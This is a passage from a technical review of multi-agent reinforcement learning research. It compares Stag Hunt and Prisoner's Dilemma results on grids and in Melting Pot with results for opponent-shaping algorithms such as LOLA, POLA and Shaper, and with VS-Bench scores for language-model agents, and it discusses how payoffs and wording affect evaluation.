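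They varied three features of the grid. The agents started either in fixed corners or at random places. The stag started either in the centre or at a random place, and moved either towards the nearest agent or at random. They trained five pairs of independent PPO learners for 4 million steps in each of the eight resulting versions.

Under this matrix, a pair that always hunts together earns 50 in total, and a pair that always forages earns 4. In five versions, the pairs consistently earned more than 4 but less than 50, so they hunted together in some episodes but not all. In the other three, the total rarely exceeded 4, which means the agents almost always foraged.

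The stag moved at random in all three of these versions. But adding randomness did not always make things worse. When the agents started in fixed corners and the stag moved at random, the agents failed if the stag started in the centre but did well if it started at a random place.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity drives agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The agents did settle on the worse equilibrium, in which both forage, but with these payoffs the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both hunt. An equilibrium is usually called risk-dominant if its action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting earns 12 on average and foraging earns 2. Hunting has the higher expected payoff whenever the partner hunts more than 3/26 of the time, or about 12%, so the agents had little reason to consider foraging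 safer.

Poor exploration is a likelier cause of these failures than distrust. Two untrained agents rarely land on a wandering stag at the same moment, so they lose 1 much more often than they gain 25. A control experiment also suggests that distrust was not the main problem, since a single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their total reward did badly in the same three versions.

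The agents learned to hunt when Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging during the first half of training and then restored it. In the three difficult versions, pairs trained this way earned between 8.4 and 15.3 each, compared with about 1.9 for foragers. Without this change, agents did not improve even with twelve times as much training and a search over the algorithm's settings. Both equilibria of the matrix therefore seem to exist on the grid too, but the matrix did not predict which one the agents would find.

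### When the matrix predicts the outcome on a map

Predictions from the matrix hold up better when researchers change the payoffs. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that policy-gradient learners are very unlikely to end up hunting stag together if the penalty for hunting stag alone is large enough. In its example, each agent earns 4 when both hunt stag. An agent that catches a hare earns 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if it doesn't, and the payoff for hunting stag alone can be -10. With these numbers, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 92% of the time. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes the resulting spiral, in which an agent that hunts stag less often gives its partner less reason to hunt stag.

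Similar switches occur in games played on grids. In a five-by-five Stag Hunt in *AllenAct* (2020), agents learned to catch the stag together when the game parameter g was 0.5, 1 or 2, but collected plants separately when it was 3. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead varied the agents' risk aversion, on a nine-by-nine grid. The less cautious agents hunted stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. The stag hunters lost much more of their return than the hare hunters when their partners behaved erratically, as the payoff matrix would suggest.

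Distance can change a game's equilibria even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, but the stag is k steps further away. With a discount factor of 0.96 per step, the stag is worth 4 × 0.96^k relative to the hare. This falls below 3 when k is 8 or more, so hunting the stag together is no longer an equilibrium.

Distance also affects what agents discover first. In a four-by-four Stag Hunt in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), selfish agents that started near the hares learned very early to catch them alone and did not learn to cooperate. Agents with social preferences learned to cooperate whether or not they started near the hares. Distances on such a small map are short, so starting near the hares probably changed the agents' early experience more than it changed the game's equilibria.

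### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Coin Game

Researchers have been trying for longer to extend opponent-aware learning beyond matrix games. LOLA agents, which account for their partner's next learning step, cooperated almost fully in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues then tested LOLA in the Coin Game, a grid world in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

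If a fraction s of the collected coins match their collector's colour, the agents' combined gain per coin is

1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1.

Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, which gives s = 0.5 and a gain of zero. LOLA agents reached about 0.8, or 60% of the best possible gain per coin. When they had to infer their partner's policy from its actions, s fell to about 0.6, or 20% of the best possible gain.

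*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao et al., 2022) reports that bugs in the original environment, such as the red agent always winning ties, make these results irreproducible. In the corrected environment, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect. The new experiments also used a later variant of LOLA, a different network and shorter episodes, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference.

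In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents that stored their five probabilities of cooperating in a table always continued to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation. When a neural network produced the probabilities instead, they did so only 41% of the time on average, although the game was the same. Part of LOLA's difficulty in larger games may therefore come from the neural networks that such games require.

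This happens because LOLA's learning step depends on how a policy's parameters encode its behaviour, so it can update two networks differently even when they behave identically. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, POLA, limits changes in the policy's behaviour rather than in its parameters. With neural networks, POLA agents cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. In the corrected Coin Game, they came close to the maximum cooperative reward and defected against a partner that always defected. Each training run took about a day on one graphics processor.

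According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), earlier work found that a variant of LOLA also achieved little in a simplified Coin Game, even when a fully cooperative reward removed the conflict of interest. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends this research to language models, lists three weaknesses: LOLA assumes knowledge of the partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. M-FOS, the algorithm introduced in the 2022 paper, instead plays many episodes against a learning partner and learns by trial and error how to influence it.

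### A known matrix inside a map

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into an algorithm called Shaper, which uses one network and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. They also used a spatial game from Melting Pot that contains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, then fire a beam to start an interaction. The mix of coins an agent holds sets its probability of cooperating, so an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with a probability of 25%. The Prisoner's Dilemma matrix then determines both agents' payoffs.

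Such a game is a useful intermediate step between small solved games and larger settings because the evaluator knows the incentives in each interaction, while the agents still have to move, explore and cope with a limited view. The table shows the rewards of each algorithm and of the naive learner it played against. The Good Shepherd is a similar algorithm without memory.

| Algorithm | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, per step | Coin Game, per episode | Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, per episode |
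|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Shaper earned the most both in the matrix game and on the map. It exploited its partner almost as much as the payoffs allow in the matrix game, whereas both did well on the map.

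Shaper achieved this with a move that isn't available in the matrix game. Early on, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left its partner mainly with Cooperate coins. The partner then earned some reward while cooperating and learned to cooperate more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that took every Defect coin could force its partner to cooperate and earn 4 while the partner earned 0. This outcome isn't an equilibrium in the matrix game because the exploited player would switch to defection, but on the map that player might have no Defect coins left to collect.

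The total reward also depends on how often agents meet. If mutual cooperation yields 3 per meeting and mutual defection yields 1, cooperation is better for the pair over a fixed period only if cooperating agents meet more than a third as often as defecting ones. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often agents meet as well as how they act when they do.

The Coin Game was a poor test of memory. The Good Shepherd did at least as well in it as Shaper, although retaliation seems to require remembering what the partner did. Khan and colleagues explain that the current position often reveals past moves. For instance, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, one agent has probably just taken the other's coin. A skilled agent could also grab every coin before a new partner reached any, so the partner learned nothing.

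Algorithms that did well with naive learners did not necessarily do well with other algorithms. On the map, two Shaper agents earned about 16 each, as did two M-FOS agents. When Shaper played M-FOS, Shaper earned only 7.3 and M-FOS only 5.1.

### Melting Pot and the latest algorithms

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) applies opponent-aware learning to one of Melting Pot's full environments. The method uses each agent's advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. An agent becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit its partner if its recent interactions have gone well, and less likely if they have gone badly. The agent therefore doesn't need to simulate its partner's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting policy resembles tit-for-tat.

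In Commons Harvest: Open, the method scored 1.63 and the next best scored 0.94. On this scale, a random agent scores 0, and an agent trained for a billion steps to exploit the test scenarios scores 1. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two bots and kept more apple patches alive than ordinary PPO agents did.

This result is the best evidence that an idea developed in the Prisoner's Dilemma can help in a much richer environment. But it comes from only two scenarios in one environment, and the score is from the best of ten training runs. The bots also don't learn during the test, so the result shows that the agents harvest well among exploiters but doesn't show that they influence how others learn.

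Later work casts some doubt on the method. It and LOQA, which it builds on, were the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce for their 2026 tournament.

Lee and colleagues' learned rule came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma but third of five in the Coin Game. The Coin Game has too many states for the rule to adjust the policy in each one, so they trained a version that could only shrink or reverse an ordinary learning step. This version learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so it behaved like a plain learner. It lacked the skill behind the original rule's success in the matrix game, probably because the simplified rule could not express it.

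### Agents built on language models

*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten games to test 15 models that process both images and text. Three of the games are mixed-motive: Coin Dilemma, based on the Coin Game; Monster Hunt, based on the Stag Hunt; and Battle of the Colors, a coordination game. Returns are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100.

| Model | Coin Dilemma | Monster Hunt | Battle of the Colors |
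|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.4 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.6 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.8 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 19.6 | −0.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 5.0 | −0.2 | 1.5 |

Over all ten games, the best model, o3, averaged 31.4, compared with 62.7 for 26 human participants. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

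Separate tests of perception and prediction help explain the low scores. In Coin Dilemma, o3 identified 86% of the visual elements correctly and predicted 59% of other agents' next actions, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was also good at collecting coins, but it scored no better than random play. This may be because, under the formula for the Coin Game, agents that take every coin regardless of colour gain nothing on balance, however skilful they are.

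Similar scores could also come from different behaviour. In Monster Hunt, the reasoning models tended to eat apples alone, the safe option, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B more often joined its partner in attacking the monster. An evaluator who knows the underlying Stag Hunt can recognise these as attempts at different equilibria.

Solved games allow a stricter test, because an evaluator can calculate what an agent could have gained by playing differently. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* makes this calculation for language-model agents in a trading game. The test matters because a high average score can hide how exploitable an agent is, as it did for Chinchilla in the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors example.

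### Famous games and the effect of wording

A language model's training data may include discussions of the game it is playing. Textbooks and websites discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, often with the same few payoffs, and many recommend tit-for-tat. A model that gives the standard answer may be recalling it instead of working out its best response. The VS-Bench games are also adapted from published ones, although the low scores suggest that any knowledge of the originals did not help the models much.

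Changing a payoff can expose a memorised answer. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier falls from 4 to 2, cooperation becomes the best response to cooperation and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. A model whose answer is still that defection is always better has not used the new payoff.

An evaluator can generate test games automatically by drawing new payoffs for each test and solving each game by computer. The draws need restrictions, since only one in twelve symmetric two-by-two games with four different payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Small payoff changes within the same type of game are also useful. If a Prisoner's Dilemma continues after each round with a probability of 0.4, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the temptation payoff is 4, which requires a probability of at least 1/3, but not when it is 5, which requires at least 1/2. A model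 that cooperates equally often in both cases is probably not responding to this incentive.

The team-production game allows an even finer test. If productivity falls from 25 to 20, each agent's effort at the equal equilibrium falls from 34.2 to 16.3. Few texts are likely to contain that answer, but any evaluator can calculate it.

New payoffs do not remove the effect of wording, however. A model might cooperate more if the instructions describe a community project than if they describe a price war, even with identical payoffs. Xu and colleagues found that telling o3 to be cooperative or self-interested considerably changed its behaviour and scores. Such a change is not necessarily a mistake, because an instruction to be cooperative may tell the model to value its partner's payoff, in which case the original equilibrium is the wrong reference.

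To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator should state the same objective throughout, such as earning as many points as possible, and vary only the story and the names and order of the actions. Lee and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their learning rule, which processes each game with the actions labelled both ways and averages the results. Testing every combination of several wordings and several sets of payoffs shows whether wording or payoffs influence the model's choices more.

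### Whether the two kinds of benchmark rank algorithms alike

A direct test of the original objection would be to train the same algorithms on solved games and on a suite such as Melting Pot, then compare the rankings. No published study appears to have done this with more than a handful of algorithms, but existing scores allow two rough comparisons.

Five algorithms in Lee and colleagues' tournament played the Coin Game and three of the matrix games. The published scores can be used to calculate the rank correlation between the algorithms' results in the Coin Game and in each matrix game, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed. The correlation is 0.6 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.9 for the Stag Hunt and −0.9 for Chicken.

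In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight if the other swerves. Shaper and M-FOS, the two best algorithms in the Coin Game, usually went straight and often crashed. The Coin Game penalizes aggressive play less, which could explain the reversal in rankings. But with only five algorithms, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction about 8% of the time.

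VS-Bench scores 15 models on both Kuhn poker, whose equilibria are known, and mixed-motive games. The rank correlation between poker scores and mixed-motive scores is 0.75 for Battle of the Colors, 0.61 for Monster Hunt and 0.16 for Coin Dilemma. General ability may account for the two higher correlations, and the 15 entries are not fully independent because some are the same model with and without extended reasoning. Kuhn poker is also zero-sum, so it doesn't test cooperation. The low correlation for Coin Dilemma fits the finding that skill at collecting coins does not raise scores unless models also show restraint.

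A proper study would need more algorithms, each with several training runs. With five algorithms, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas with 16, as many as Pant and Yu trained, a rank correlation of about 0.5 would be enough.
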